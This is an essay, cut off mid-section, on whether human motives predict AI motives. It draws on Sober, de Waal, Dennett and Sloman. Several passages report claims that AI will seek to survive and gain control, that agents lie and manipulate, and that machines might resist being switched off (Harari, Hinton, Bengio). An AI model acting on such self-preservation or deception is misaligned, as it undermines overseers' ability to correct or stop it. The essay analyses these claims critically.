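# Is human motivation a reliable guide to the motives of artificial minds?

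## Judging another mind's motives by one's own

People predict what others will do largely by working out what those others want, and the most readily available evidence is what they would want themselves. A shopkeeper can guess that an unlocked till would tempt a thief without having studied thieves. Many predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), both hopeful and fearful, rely on the same habit. Philosophers have argued since at least the nineteenth century about when the habit is sound, first for other people and then for animals. AI raises the question again because machines now hold conversations, write software and work on a task for hours, but the process that produces them has little in common with birth and growing up.

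Judging the motives of something non-human by one's own is called anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as the attribution of human-like properties, including motivations, to non-human entities. An attribution can fit this definition and still be true. Calling a dog hungry and calling a thundercloud angry are both anthropomorphism, but only the claim about the thundercloud is mistaken.

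People find it hard to stop judging other minds by their own. Freire and colleagues trace this habit partly to people's own mental lives being their most accessible model of a mind, and partly to evolution. The psychologist Justin Barrett argues that people inherited a bias towards seeing agents because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator did an ancestor little harm, whereas mistaking a predator for a bush could be fatal. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers who watched geometric shapes move about a screen described pursuit, conflict and fear. Fluent language is a stronger cue, since until recently only people produced it. The impression that a machine wants something is therefore weak evidence that it does, because people would have that impression either way.

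### Two predictions from human nature

At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a version of the prediction that a very clever machine will want power. In the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he argues that four billion years of evolution have shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". He compares leaders who bring in AI to fight their wars to Vortigern, the king of the Britons who, in a story that is part myth, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries and lost the country to them. Harari also says that recent AI agents have acquired a will to survive and have learned to lie, but he bases his general rule on animals and relies on the example of soldiers to get from lying and manipulation to seizing a country.

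Others use human behaviour to predict that AI will be kind. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares about humans alone, because the AI will be sentient too. His evidence is human empathy for animals, which he attributes to people modelling others with the same brain circuit they use to model themselves, because that is the most efficient way to do it. *Solace*, an essay on superintelligence and goodness, notes that exceptionally gifted children, those with IQs in the 99.99th percentile, often show a deep concern for justice and for other people, and concludes that smarter systems lean towards kindness.

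Either prediction needs a reason to think that what is true of people will be true of the machine. The example of the gifted children doesn't provide one, because children inherit a capacity for attachment and sympathy. At most, it shows how kindness varies with intelligence among creatures that can already be kind. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might improve an agent's conduct. The agent might find that good behaviour serves its interests, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that each is either insufficient or unlikely to occur in a highly intelligent AI unless somebody deliberately designs for it.

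Critics make the same complaint about the prediction that AI will seek power. In a talk for Big Think, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the prediction "a projection of alpha male's psychology onto the very concept of intelligence". In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that seeking dominance seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They point out that male elephants fight for dominance, while female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (2026), Cashmore argues that people fear a machine revolt because they attribute to machines human emotions and drives that machines lack.

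These critics have a point, but a smaller one than they tend to suggest. Exposing a projection removes one reason for a belief, which may still be true for another reason. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, expects any smart AI to quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. This prediction barely depends on human nature, because it is about what helps with almost any goal, and it would stand even if no male animal had ever fought for rank. In the same speech, Hinton proposes that developers give AI "maternal instincts", because a mother controlled by her baby is, he says, the only model available of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. That proposal depends entirely on human nature, since it relies on a single relationship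 that evolution built into mammals. Keeping these two kinds of claim apart requires a few definitions.

### Wanting money

A motive is a lasting disposition to bring about some states of the world, or to perform some kinds of action, that observers can use to explain and predict behaviour. A system can have a motive in this sense whether or not it feels anything. A chess program is disposed to protect its king, and observers can predict its moves from that without knowing whether it is conscious.

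A woman who wants money might work weekend shifts, compare savings accounts and turn down a holiday. She says she is saving for a flat so that her daughter can live near her school. Money and the flat are both instrumental goals for her, meaning that she pursues them because they help with another goal. Her daughter's happiness may be a final goal, something she pursues for its own sake. A miser might work the same shifts and open the same accounts with nothing to buy, because money is the miser's final goal. Nobody could tell the two apart from their behaviour week to week, but if each were given a flat, the woman would ease off while the miser would carry on.

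An innate drive is a motive built in by evolution, such as hunger, fear or the wish for status. Nobody has an innate drive for money, since coins are less than three thousand years old, but an innate wish for status may well explain a person's interest in it. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he finds social drives like this mysterious. It is easy to imagine how genes could create a liking for a certain smell, because a smell is a chemical. Working out one's standing in a group takes a large part of the brain, yet evolution somehow made people care about it so reliably that even those with serious emotional problems usually do.

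An innate drive is also distinct from the reason it evolved. Hunger spread because animals that ate left more offspring, but a hungry person wants food and need not be thinking about offspring.

Which motives a machine might share with people depends partly on how human motives divide between these kinds. One contributor to the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, reports having run several companies without ever wanting to dominate anyone, and suggests that most people want money and power for other ends, such as doing a good job, impressing the neighbours or living in luxury. This is one person's introspection, so it is limited evidence. If it is roughly right, though, Pinker's reassurance is less comforting, because an agent could lack the alpha male's drive altogether and still gather power for the reasons an ordinary manager does.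 Anything that has plans and can buy things could share the saver's interest in money, but having plans and being able to buy things would not give it a reason to share her neighbour's wish for admiration.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the machines at issue today are language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The numbers start out random, so the first outputs are noise.

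Pre-training, the first stage, gets the model to produce prose instead of noise. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, most of it by human writers. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and a training program compares them with the fragment the writer used. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that fragment, so a probability of 0.5 results in a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 in a penalty of about 4.6. The program then shifts the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of fragments. The model picks up whatever helps with prediction, and nobody writes in any grammar, facts or goals. Since people wrote the text, much of what helps is information about people, such as how an angry letter continues or what a character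 in a thriller does when someone points a gun.

A model fresh from pre-training will continue any document in any voice. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it examples of good replies, then score replies it produces itself and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says this stage promotes responses in which the assistant is knowledgeable and helpful and suppresses those in which it is ineffective or harmful. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe post-training as bringing out and refining one persona, the assistant, from among the many characters the model learned to simulate in pre-training.

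Such a system could therefore acquire a motive in two ways, by imitating human writers or through the rewards it receives afterwards, and neither resembles the way humans acquire hunger.

### The argument from analogy

In 1865 John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of judging others by oneself, in answer to the question of how anyone knows that other people have minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* explains, Mill argued that other people have bodies like his own, which he knew in his own case to be the precondition of feeling, and that they show the outward signs that his own feelings cause. The general argument is that if I do B because I have the mental property M, and you have a body like mine and also do B, then you probably have M. Both predictions about clever machines rely on this inference, with a motive in place of M.

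The standard objection is that the argument generalises from one case. The philosopher John Dupré, whom Benham quotes as a representative critic, says that an induction from one observed case to a population of billions is "hardly deserving of the title". Critics also object that nobody can check the conclusion, because nobody can look inside another mind. This objection carries weight against claims about pain, but much less against claims about motives, because a disposition affects conduct over time and a patient observer can test for it. Norman Malcolm, drawing on Wittgenstein, objected that nobody learns from their own case what thoughts and feelings are. His objection also concerns inner experience more than dispositions.

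Defenders have tried to answer the objection that the inference rests on a single case. A. J. Ayer replied that a person observes the link between mental states and behaviour many times and in many settings, which provides a large body of evidence. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson held that one's own case can be enough to establish the link. Hyslop later argued that the inference should run from like causes to like effects: my brain states produce my mental states, your brain is in similar states, and so you have similar mental states. It should not run from like effects to like causes, because similar behaviour can have quite different sources. Hyslop's version works well between two people. But a chatbot resembles a person in its behaviour, while the physical causes of that behaviour are very different, so inferring its mental states from the resemblance would mean starting from like effects,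 as Hyslop warned against.

The philosopher Elliott Sober changed the terms of the dispute in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000). He begins by observing that some inferences from oneself to others are sensible and others are silly. If I drink because I am thirsty, I can reasonably suppose that you do too, but my owning a purple bow tie is no reason to suppose that you own one. Both inferences start from a single case, so the number of observations cannot explain the difference. In Sober's view, Ayer's countless occasions do not help either, because they all come from one mind, the observer's own.

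Sober asks the reader to imagine two urns full of coloured balls. A single draw from the first may be informative about the second if some common process filled both, but if their contents are independent, even a thousand draws would be no evidence. Anyone who says that one's own case is no evidence about others is therefore making a factual claim, that the cases are unconnected, which may be false.

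### Relatives, near and far

Human motives can be evidence about the motives of other animals because we share ancestors with them. Sober borrows a method that biologists use to reconstruct family trees, which favours the hypothesis that requires fewer changes along the branches. Suppose that humans and another species both show behaviour B, that humans do it because of mechanism M, and that the other species does it through either M or a different mechanism, A. Suppose also that their remote ancestors had neither mechanism. If both species have M, one change is enough, since M could have arisen once in a common ancestor and passed down to both. If the other species has A, the tree needs at least two changes, so the human case counts in favour of M.

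Sober does not treat this preference for economy as a brute rule. It follows from probabilities, on three assumptions: that descendants tend to resemble their ancestors more than chance would have it, that no change is either certain or impossible, and that lineages evolve independently once they have split. Given those, with the human as Self and the other animal as Other,

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A).

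In words, humans are more likely to have M if the other species has it than if it doesn't. The inequality doesn't specify how much more likely, so the human case could be strong evidence that the other species has M, or barely any.

A simple model of an evolutionary tree explains why close relatives are better guides than distant ones. Each branch has a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how faithfully the trait persists along it, and the correlation between two species is the product of the coefficients on the path that joins them. To use invented figures, two close relatives joined by branches of 0.9 and 0.9 have a correlation of 0.81, while two distant relatives joined by branches of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45 have a correlation of about 0.2. Sober notes that correlation declines with distance if traits change at similar rates in different branches, which biologists commonly assume but which is not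 a law.

The primatologist Frans de Waal had reached the same conclusion from years of watching apes. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, de Waal (1997) describes Georgia, a chimpanzee at a research centre who would fill her mouth at a tap when she saw visitors coming, mingle innocently with the other chimpanzees, sometimes for minutes, and then drench whoever came close. Scientific tradition discouraged calling this mischief. Under an old rule known as Morgan's canon, after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, researchers should prefer an explanation in terms of a lower mental faculty wherever one will do. Sober points out that the canon reduces the risk of seeing a mind where there is none but raises the risk of missing one. De Waal coined the word anthropodenial for the second mistake, a failure to see what is humanlike in other animals or animal-like in people. Humans and chimpanzees split from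 a common ancestor only about six or seven million years ago. If two such close relatives act in the same way, de Waal argues, the processes behind the act are probably the same.

De Waal puts limits on judging other animals' motives by one's own. A rhesus monkey that bares its teeth in a grin looks delighted to a newcomer, but only someone who knows the species' habits can tell that it is signalling submission. De Waal thinks researchers should use their own reactions as a source of hypotheses. A researcher who suspects that a chimpanzee is giving a false alarm to cover a theft of food, for example, should then work out what evidence would show it. Even with our nearest relatives, the results are mixed. The magazine Sapiens calls the idea that chimpanzee violence, hunting and tool use can explain the human versions "mostly wrong", even though the two species share much of their DNA.

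Aquarium keepers and laboratory workers have long reported octopuses that squirt water at people, sometimes at the same person repeatedly. This resembles what Georgia does. But the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal, and the branches in between include clams, snails, starfish and many fish that don't behave this way. The simplest evolutionary tree therefore has the behaviour arising twice. Sober shows that in such a case simplicity favours neither a shared mechanism nor different ones, because a behaviour that arose twice could as easily have two mechanisms as one. He makes the same point about "slave-making" in ants and humans, where the shared word is no reason to expect a shared psychology. The case for a shared mechanism is weaker still when nervous systems are known to differ, and most of an octopus's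 neurons are in its arms. Researchers have to study octopuses themselves to find out whether the squirting is play, annoyance or something that has no human name.

Ancestry also explains why the inference works well among people and where it fails. All living humans are closely related and have much the same brain, so one person's thirst, fear and concern for reputation are good evidence of another's. In Sober's other example of a bad inference, a man walks down State Street at lunchtime because he craves spicy food, and he assumes everyone else on the pavement is there for the same reason. Such tastes come from individual histories, so shared ancestry is little evidence that other people have them.

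### Four grounds for expecting a human motive elsewhere

Sober notes that people share no ancestors with computers, and that having built them to produce certain behaviours is arguably no reason to think that the mechanism inside resembles the human one. Sober goes further with creatures from another planet, speculating that one's own case would be no evidence at all about their minds. An observer could still study their behaviour and form theories about it, but without relying on introspection.

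Sober's examples of computers in 2000 were a machine that plays good chess and one that passes for human in conversation. Sober did not consider a machine that had learned from human beings, but the same reasoning allows for one. Ancestry matters only because it connects the two minds, and Sober lists other connections that would serve. Students of the same teacher resemble one another without being related, and two neighbours may both have influenza because it is going round their town. The absence of common ancestors is therefore weaker evidence against shared motives than it seems. One might expect a human motive in another mind on four separate grounds, and the wish to stay alive can illustrate all of them.

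De Waal relies on shared descent, the idea that two minds resemble each other because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor. A chimpanzee and a human both struggle when something tries to kill them, and both very likely inherited that disposition from animals that lived long before either species.

Two minds can resemble each other because similar selection pressures shaped both, even if they share no ancestor. If life began separately on another planet, animals there that made no effort to avoid death would still leave fewer young than those that did. Judging another mind's motives by one's own on this basis requires both minds to have a history of the right kind of selection. AI did not evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for it to have the drives that natural selection produced.

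Two minds can also resemble each other because they face the same problem, and anything pursuing goals in their situation would do the same, much as two strangers who add up the same column of figures arrive at the same total. Hinton's two subgoals are examples. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, reasoned similarly in an interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, saying that an agent needs to preserve itself to achieve almost any mission.

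Bengio's second reason, in the same answer, is an instance of copying, in which one mind resembles another because it was trained on what the other produced. Bengio says that AI systems learn to imitate people in pre-training and so acquire many human drives, including the wish not to die. Copying is the most direct of the four connections because human minds are among the causes of the machine's dispositions. It also depends least on how useful a motive is to its owner. People have written as much about jealousy and homesickness as about the fear of death, so a system could copy those motives too, whether or not they are useful to it.

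Bengio's two possible explanations for the same behaviour lead to different expectations. If a machine resists being switched off because it has a task to finish, the resistance should fade once the task is done or someone else can take it over. If it has absorbed a fear of death from novels and diaries, it might resist even with no task to finish, and it might respond to what affects frightened people, such as reassurance or a farewell. When someone predicts an AI's behaviour by appealing only to "human nature", we can't tell which explanation they mean, or when the prediction would fail.

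A machine shares no biological ancestor with humans, though successive versions of a model may inherit from one another. Shared descent makes it dependable to infer other people's motives from one's own, and tolerable to do the same with chimpanzees. Without it, the inference to a machine's motives must rest on the other three grounds.

A more sweeping argument is that human motivation is no guide at all, because humans are too small and unrepresentative a sample of possible minds to show what other minds would want. Ball (2022) traces the phrase "space of possible minds" to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman. This space is an enormous region of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls design space, the set of all possible designs. Evolution has produced only a small fraction of the minds that are possible, and human minds are a tiny part of that fraction.

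## Dennett's space of possible designs

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) builds up the idea of design space from "The Library of Babel", Jorge Luis Borges's short story about a library that holds every possible book, in no order. Books make a good starting point because they are easy to count. Dennett then moves to genomes, and finally to designs of every kind.

Suppose that each book has 500 pages of 2,000 characters, or a million characters in all, and that there are 100 possible characters, including letters, punctuation marks and the blank space. There are then 100^1,000,000 possible books, or 1 followed by two million zeros. The observable universe contains about 100^40 particles, or 1 followed by 80 zeros. A single 50-character line can be filled in 100^50 ways, which is already more than the number of particles.

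Ordinary words for big numbers are inadequate here, so Dennett coins two capitalised terms. "Vast" is short for "very much more than astronomically", and "Vanishing" describes a correspondingly small chance or share. The books made up entirely of grammatical English sentences are Vast in number, yet they are a Vanishing part of the library. Human minds may likewise be a Vanishing share of all possible minds, even if there could be Vastly many different ones.

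The library is also a space with a million dimensions, one for each character position in a book, and the distance between two books is the number of positions where they differ. *Moby-Dick* has about 100 million immediate neighbours, since any of its million characters could change to any of 99 others. A copy with a thousand misprints, two to a page, would still be recognisable, and there are more than 10^5,000 such copies. A chain of single-character changes leads from *Moby-Dick* to *David Copperfield*, but someone following it would see almost nothing except nonsense and could not tell which way to go.

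Dennett's second library, the Library of Mendel, contains every possible genome. DNA uses four chemical letters, and the human genome is about three billion letters long, so writing one out would take some 3,000 of Borges's volumes. There are 4^3,000,000,000 sequences of that length, or roughly a 1 followed by 1.8 billion zeros. Any of these molecules would be chemically stable if somebody made it. Nearly all of them could not produce a living thing, and the genomes that have ever existed are a Vanishing fraction of the library.

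Dennett admits that he is simplifying. A genome does nothing without living machinery to read it, so a complete set of dinosaur DNA would not be enough to make a dinosaur. Whether an organism can live also depends on its surroundings. And stretches of DNA do not correspond in any simple way to features of the body. Anyone can describe a giraffe with green stripes, but there may be no genome that would grow into one. Being able to describe a creature or a mind therefore does not guarantee that anything could build it.

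### From where, and by what process?

Philosophers distinguish several grades of possibility. Superman is logically possible because the stories about him don't contradict themselves, but he is physically impossible because no physical object can fly faster than light. A small flying horse might not break any law of physics, but it would need four legs and a pair of wings, and mammals inherited a four-limbed body plan from fish. Six-limbed mammals may have been possible once and no longer are, or they may only be extremely unlikely.

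Dennett proposes to think about such cases in terms of accessibility rather than settle them with a yes or no. He defines something as biologically possible if it is an organism with an accessible genome, or a feature of what such a genome produces. The definition is incomplete until someone specifies the starting point and the process for reaching the genome. Life several billion years ago was very far from producing tigers, because complex cells and oxygen-producing plants had to evolve first. Breeders could never produce plants that glow in the dark, but genetic engineers did so by giving some plants a firefly's genes. The glowing plant's genome was already in the Library of Mendel, and genetic engineering made it accessible.

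Possibility then becomes a matter of degree. Dennett wants to be able to rank ten-pound tomatoes, aquatic dogs, flying horses and flying trees by how hard they are to reach. He concedes that some philosophers will not accept this as a definition of possibility, and he is content to call it a replacement for one. He also concedes that his account takes physical possibility for granted.

The Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896, illustrates how much the search process affects which designs evolution finds. Suppose that exactly one way of wiring an animal's brain gives it a valuable skill, and that every other wiring is useless. Natural selection will almost never find that wiring, because getting near it brings no advantage, and an animal born with it will probably mate with one that lacks it and fail to pass it on. But if animals can rewire themselves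 a little during their lives, by trial and error, and keep the skill once they find it, those born close to the right wiring will tend to find it sooner and leave more young. Over generations, the population will move towards it.

Dennett uses the term "crane" for a part of the design process that speeds up natural selection locally and is itself a product of earlier, slower selection. Sexual reproduction and genetic engineering are both cranes. He contrasts cranes with skyhooks, which would provide a miraculous lift with nothing underneath them, and he thinks there are none. *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001), a later address to the American Philosophical Association, describes the mind itself as a crane made of cranes. It can move through design space far faster than natural selection because it uses so much work already done. On this account, a mind is both a product of evolution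 and a new way of finding designs, and the designs human engineers can reach are little evidence of what evolution could have reached without them.

### Designs that turn up more than once

In chess, a move is forced when every other legal move loses. Dennett argues that living things face forced moves too. Complex molecules break down over time, so anything alive, on any planet, has to take in fresh material and repair itself. It also needs a boundary, because an organism that tried to preserve everything around it would waste its effort.

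Eyes are less strictly necessary, since plants do well without them. But sight gives a creature that moves through a well-lit, transparent medium accurate information about distant things with little effort, and eyes have evolved independently dozens of times. Dennett calls a behavioural talent that greatly improves its owner's chances a "good trick", and the term also fits any design so useful that independent searches tend to find it.

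Dennett imagines that astronomers make contact with intelligent beings on another planet, and asks which similarities to us should be surprising. If the aliens used our arithmetic, we shouldn't be surprised, because arithmetic is right. Counting in tens would be more surprising, since people probably do so because they have ten fingers. If the aliens wrote the numerals 1, 2 and 3 as we do, we would be certain of some historical connection, because Vastly many shapes would work equally well as numerals and the chance that two independent searches would settle on the same ones is Vanishing.

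The same reasoning can catch plagiarists. Dennett had heard that the publishers of *Who's Who* slip a few invented people into the book. A rival could compile the true entries through honest research, but could get the invented ones only by copying.

This gives a rough test of whether a machine copied a motive from people. If a machine wanted to keep its options open, that alone would not connect it with human beings, since the wish may be a good trick that many kinds of agent would find. If it felt bound to return a dinner invitation, copying would be by far the most likely explanation, because that motive is full of local detail that no general problem requires. The test is less useful for ruling out copying, since a machine may have copied a useful motive from people even though it could have arrived at it unaided.

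### Where a machine belongs

Dennett's central claim is that organisms and artefacts share a single design space, in which everything that exists is connected. A biologist cannot judge whether a spider's genome is viable without considering the web, which is part of the spider's normal equipment. Dams are likewise part of a beaver's normal equipment, and books are part of a person's. Natural selection produced human designers, so what they make also comes indirectly from the Tree of Life, the branching record of descent that joins all living things.

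Dennett applies this to future technology. Anything technology produces will count as biologically possible, provided that the technologists, their tools and their methods are on the Tree of Life. An artificial mind built by people would be on it too. Engineers start from where they are, with the tools they have, and reach what is accessible from there, so the common picture of an AI as a random point in design space is wrong. Dennett adds that the simplest hypothesis about any new design is that most of it copies earlier designs, because design takes a lot of effort and copying saves it.

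AI's place on the same tree of designs as humans is not enough to show that it will have human motives. Bicycles are on that tree too, in the sense that matters to Dennett, and they have no motives. A machine is connected to its makers by what they put into it, deliberately or without noticing, rather than by shared descent. The unity of design space implies that some such connection exists, but leaves open which human traits, if any, the machine has acquired through it.

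A thought experiment in Dennett's address helps with this question. Dr Frankenstein builds a creature named Spakesheare, which sits up and writes a play called *Spamlet*. Dennett asks who the play's author is. He thinks the answer depends on where the design work took place, not on whether Spakesheare is made of silicon or protein, and finding out where requires looking inside the creature.

At one extreme, the complete text is already in Spakesheare's memory, so Frankenstein is the author and the robot is an elaborate printer. If Spakesheare ran the text through a spell-checker first, it would do a measurable but Vanishing share of the work. At the other extreme, Frankenstein gives the robot an obsessive desire to write a play and a virtual past, with false memories of evenings at the theatre, books, unrequited loves and shameful betrayals. Prompted by a news item, the robot searches its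 memories, joins fragments together, discards most of them, judges what is left and judges its own judgements, until it has a play that Frankenstein could not have foreseen. In that case, most of the work on *Spamlet* happened inside Spakesheare.

Dennett thought that real machines had already reached this position. The programmers of IBM's Deep Blue could not have beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov themselves, so Dennett credited Deep Blue with the win. EMI, a program by the composer David Cope, analysed the works of Bach, Mozart and others and wrote new pieces in their styles. When Cope fed it the work of many composers at once, along with its own output, it developed a style of its own that still showed their influence.

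Dennett asks about authorship, but the same question applies to the robot's motives, and the answer there is more mixed. Frankenstein installed the desire to write. If the false memories of betrayal leave Spakesheare with a grudge, the grudge follows a human pattern. If the robot ends up preferring short scenes after hundreds of failed drafts, that preference comes from its own search. A single machine could therefore have motives with different histories. Human nature would be a good guide to the grudge and a poor one to the preference for short scenes. It would be a guide to the desire to write only if one knew something about Frankenstein.

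### From designs to minds

Dennett's arithmetic shows that actual genomes are a Vanishing fraction of possible ones, and he says the same of actual designs in general. The claim that human minds, or human motives, are a Vanishing fraction of the possible kinds is a different one, which others added later. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has described human minds as a tiny subset of possible minds.

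When Dennett writes about the variety of minds, he is more interested in the steps between them than in their number. In the address he asks his audience to fill the gap between a bee and Bach with mixed cases, each barely different from its neighbours, from "protominds" through copycat minds to minds of genius. His *Kinds of Minds* (1996) sorts creatures by how they find out what to do. Some have only the responses they were born with. Others try things and repeat what works, and others test an action in imagination first. People also borrow thinking tools, such as words, from their culture.

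Sloman's 1984 paper on the space of possible minds came over a decade before *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*. Sloman wanted the study of mind to include what researchers had learned about animals and computers. According to the extract from Ball's book in Big Think, he held that the space is neither a dichotomy, with a single line between things with minds and things without, nor a smooth continuum.

In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) pairs this design space, the possible designs for behaving systems, with niche space, the possible sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. As the diversity of life demonstrates, a design is better or worse only relative to a niche, and usually it is better in some respects and worse in others. Sloman's example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. The test corresponds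 to a tiny part of niche space, and a machine that passed it easily might be unable to learn to fly an airliner.

A motive can suit one niche and not another. An urge to bury nuts helps a squirrel that has to survive a hard winter, but would not help one that has food all year. Sloman also points out that a niche's requirements need not be the agent's own. For genes to spread, animals may sometimes have to act in ways that are irrational from their own point of view. Anyone who expects a human motive in a machine should therefore ask what requirement the motive meets in people, and whether the machine has to meet it too.

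Sloman is also interested in routes through the space, including which ones a single individual can take. A frog's egg can become a frog, but he suspects that nothing could make it grow into a giraffe. He does not know whether a long series of generations could get from frog to giraffe, perhaps by way of something simpler. Some routes cross sharp breaks, such as the one between purely reactive creatures, which some insects may be, and deliberative ones. A reactive creature responds as soon as something triggers it, while a deliberative one can represent several possible actions and compare them before acting.

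This seems to conflict with Dennett's gradient from bee to Bach, but the two can be reconciled because small steps in design can produce jumps in the result. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett notes that a minimal change in a genome can make a large difference to the animal. He imagines a species that could grow tusks of twenty or forty centimetres but, because of how its genes work, never thirty. Similarly, two minds with very similar designs might still want quite different things.

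In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London, adopts Sloman's phrase and uses it to cover the minds that have evolved on Earth, those of any extraterrestrials, those that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial mind that people might build. He is mainly interested in how consciousness is distributed across this space, which is a separate question from what the minds in it want.

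### A space without agreed dimensions

The two libraries are spaces in a strict sense. Each has a fixed number of positions and a fixed alphabet, so one can count its items and measure the distance between any two. But there is no agreed list of the dimensions along which minds vary, and no agreed way to measure the distance between, say, a crow and a chess program.

The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised a similar difficulty about all merely possible things. He asked how many possible fat men are standing in an empty doorway, whether there are more possible thin ones, and how anyone would tell two of them apart. Dennett quotes these questions and has an answer for genomes, which count as different if they differ by a single letter. That answer depends on DNA having an alphabet. We have no similar rule for telling possible minds apart, so we can't say how many of them are jealous.

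One response is to supply an alphabet. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, begins by equating all minds with software. Programs are strings of symbols, so a library could hold every possible program, and Dennett observes that the Library of Babel already contains a description of every possible computer. But the distance between two strings is a poor measure of the distance between two minds. Changing one character can stop a program from running, while two programs with hardly a line in common may behave identically. Comparing the code of two minds letter by letter would therefore reveal very little about whether their motives are similar.

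An alphabet for describing designs also doesn't justify claims about what most minds are like. *Artificial Fun* (2016) treats the space of minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms, notes that human minds can perform only a limited number of them, and concludes that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours. The conclusion doesn't follow, because an algorithm that no human could carry out may still be a stupid one. Counting programs may even support the opposite conclusion. Dennett reports that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, considered all possible computing processes and found that the Vast majority do almost nothing.

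Yampolskiy argues that the number of possible minds is infinite, but "most" has no meaning in an infinite collection until someone decides how to weigh its members. For example, half of the whole numbers are even in the usual order, but only a third are if we list two odd numbers for every even one, although the new list still contains every number exactly once. Likewise, without a rule for weighing minds, the claim that human minds are a dot in the space of minds may be a fair picture of how much variety is conceivable, but it doesn't measure what share of possible minds are human.

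People who work with design spaces professionally tend to treat the dimensions as a choice. *Design Spaces and How Software Designers Use Them* (2024) explains that software designers select a few dimensions to suit their purpose and often change them as they understand the problem better. *Initiative and Materiality* (2023) quotes the design researcher William Gaver, who goes further and argues that design creates the spaces it works in and that they "do not pre-exist their manifestation". This criticism doesn't apply to Dennett's libraries, because the alphabet and the length determine their contents, but a space of minds is more vulnerable to it.

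*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) plots possible minds on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. Shanahan calls the diagram "obviously philosophically problematic" and says its purpose is purely rhetorical. Dennett also cautions, in a note to his address, that mapping evolution onto a space comes so naturally that it may hide the limits of the metaphor.

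The objection seriously weakens claims about proportions and distances. It is much less of a problem for questions about accessibility, which don't require a description of the whole space. Engineers can find out by experiment what kinds of system a given training method tends to produce from a given starting point. Researchers can also still compare agents along a single dimension, such as how hard they will work to avoid being switched off, without knowing how many other dimensions there are.

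*Cognition spaces* (2026) takes this more modest course in mapping minds. It draws three separate spaces instead of one, including a space for brains and artificial agents and another for people working with AI systems. It places known cases in each and looks for clusters and gaps. It suggests that the gaps may mark regions that are effectively inaccessible because of physical constraints, evolutionary constraints or engineering difficulties.

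Gaps can have other causes, however. Shanahan's diagram has an empty corner for beings that are highly conscious and not at all like humans, which he calls the void of inscrutability. He leaves it empty because he thinks the word "conscious" does not apply to something whose behaviour nobody could ever make sense of, so the gap comes from how we use the word. Dennett thinks most of the emptiness in the Library of Mendel needs no special explanation. Your grandparents could have had many more children than they did, but there was no time for those aunts and uncles to be born.

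If no known animal combines great intelligence with complete indifference to its own survival, that might be because the combination is incoherent, or because natural selection can't produce it, since selection removes animals that don't look after themselves. An engineer, with a different starting point and process, could build such a mind only in the second case.

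## How much of the space evolution has explored

The sweeping argument against using humans as a guide depends on the premise that evolution has explored only a small part of the space of possible minds. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no list of possible minds to compare with the actual ones. Biologists have checked similar claims about shells, skeletons and proteins, whose possible forms they can at least describe. Their estimates of the share evolution has explored range from almost none to almost all.

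The answers differ so much partly because "small" can mean different things. Evolution might have tried a tiny share of all possible sequences and a small share of the designs that work, but a large share of the kinds of solution. Similarly, a large country's bridges are a negligible share of all the ways to arrange steel and stone, and a small share of the bridges that would stand up if built, but the country may well have every main kind, including beam, arch and suspension bridges.

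Arithmetic is enough to show that evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of possible protein sequences, as it was for genomes. Buchholz, Fademrecht and Pleiss (2017), in *Percolation in protein sequence space*, estimate that a medium-sized protein has about 10^400 possible sequences, of which life may have tried up to 10^43. But nearly all the untried sequences would have no function, and whether evolution has missed much that works is an empirical question.

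### Shells and skeletons

The palaeontologist David Raup made the first well-known attempt to compare actual forms with possible ones. A coiled shell is a tube that widens as it winds around an axis. *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems* (Raup, 1966) described its shape with three numbers: how fast the tube widens, how far it lies from the axis, and how far it moves along the axis with each turn. Changing these numbers can turn a snail's shell into a clam's or an ammonite's. Raup treated the numbers as the three dimensions of a cube and used computers to draw shells from all parts of the cube, including many that no animal has.

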